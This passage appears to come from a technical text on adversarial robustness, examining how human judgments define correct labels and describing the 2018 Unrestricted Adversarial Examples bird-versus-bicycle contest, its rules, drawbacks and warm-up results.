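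If observers may decline to label a picture, f is undefined for some pictures. The pure-inputs definition excludes these pictures, so it requires label preservation only for recognisable ones. The error-region test needs an explicit exception for pictures without a label, since otherwise any label the classifier gave them would differ from "no label" and count as an error.

A classifier may also be allowed to abstain. Under the prediction-change test, moving from "cat" to "I do not know" is a change of answer, so the definition must specify whether it counts as an error. If abstaining never counts as an error, a classifier that always abstains gets a perfect score, so the definition must also require the classifier to answer a minimum share of inputs.

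A definition that relies on several observers must also include a rule for combining their judgments. If 80 per cent of people would call a picture a bird, it counts as a bird under the 70 per cent rule from the experiment on altered digits. A panel that must agree unanimously would accept it with a probability of 51 per cent (0.8³) if the panel has three members, and 11 per cent if it has ten. The size of the panel and the required level of agreement therefore affect which pictures belong to X.

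### A contest without a radius

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that dropped ε and relied on human agreement instead. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and the rules were as follows:

1. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and makes its code and parameters public.
2. To qualify, the classifier must answer at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary photographs without a mistake. It may abstain on the rest.
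3. Attackers may submit any picture at all, including new photographs, computer renderings and small perturbations of existing pictures.
4. At least three judges examine each picture. If any of them is unsure, the organisers discard it.
5. If the judges all see one class and the classifier gives the other, the classifier has lost. Abstaining is always safe.
6. The first classifier to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

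A judge could answer "definitely yes" only when confident that no other judge would say no. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, completely visible and at least half the size of the picture. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) explain that they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. They would discard a picture of a bird riding a bicycle, for example.

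In terms of the pure-inputs definition, the contest sets P to every picture the judges would accept and ε to 0. Each neighbourhood then contains only its centre, so F is trivially robust over P and has no adversarial examples in the sense of Eykholt and colleagues. The contest instead requires F(x) to be f(x) or "abstain" for every x in P, so it tests ordinary correctness on the worst picture an attacker can find rather than on average.

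Using human judgments as the ground truth removes the assumption that an attack preserves the image's label. If an attacker repaints a bird until every judge sees a bicycle, the correct label becomes "bicycle", and a classifier that still labels it "bird" loses. The contest can therefore catch these invariance examples, which robust accuracy counts as correct.

The contest also covers pictures far from any test image. Brown and colleagues estimate that L∞ neighbourhoods of 16 grey levels around the ImageNet test images contain at most one in 10^4,494 of all possible pictures, but their formula gives about one in 10^47,354. Either figure is a poor measure of the extra coverage, because nearly all possible pictures look like static, which no judge would accept.

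The main drawback is that human judges must look at every attack. Nobody can list P or run a verifier over it, so surviving for 90 days would be evidence about the attackers' skill and effort, but not a proof of robustness. The visibility conditions exclude much of what a camera on a road would record, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a car. A cautious classifier could also win by abstaining on everything unusual, which the rules explicitly allow.

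Requiring unanimity is also less strict than it appears when attackers can try again. Suppose each judge has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a borderline picture. Three independent judges would all accept it one time in eight, but an attacker who submitted ten similar pictures would have a 74 per cent chance of getting at least one past all three. The rules allowed each team ten submissions a day and let defenders appeal to a review board, which could ask for more judges or decide the case itself.

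### What came of the contest

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, all of which used small perturbations or shifts and rotations. The repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these results, which give accuracy when each classifier answers 80 per cent of the pictures:

| Classifier | Unaltered | Shifts and rotations | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
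|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network, 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had warned that a classifier could defeat fixed attacks without being robust. As an example, they wrote a few lines of code that added random noise to each picture and hid the network's scores, which stopped both the L∞ and L2 attacks.

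The organisers wrote that they were verifying the last entry and preparing to launch the full two-sided contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of this notice dated April 2020. The contest apparently never opened. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page, updated in December 2025, still lists the last code change as 17 September 2020.
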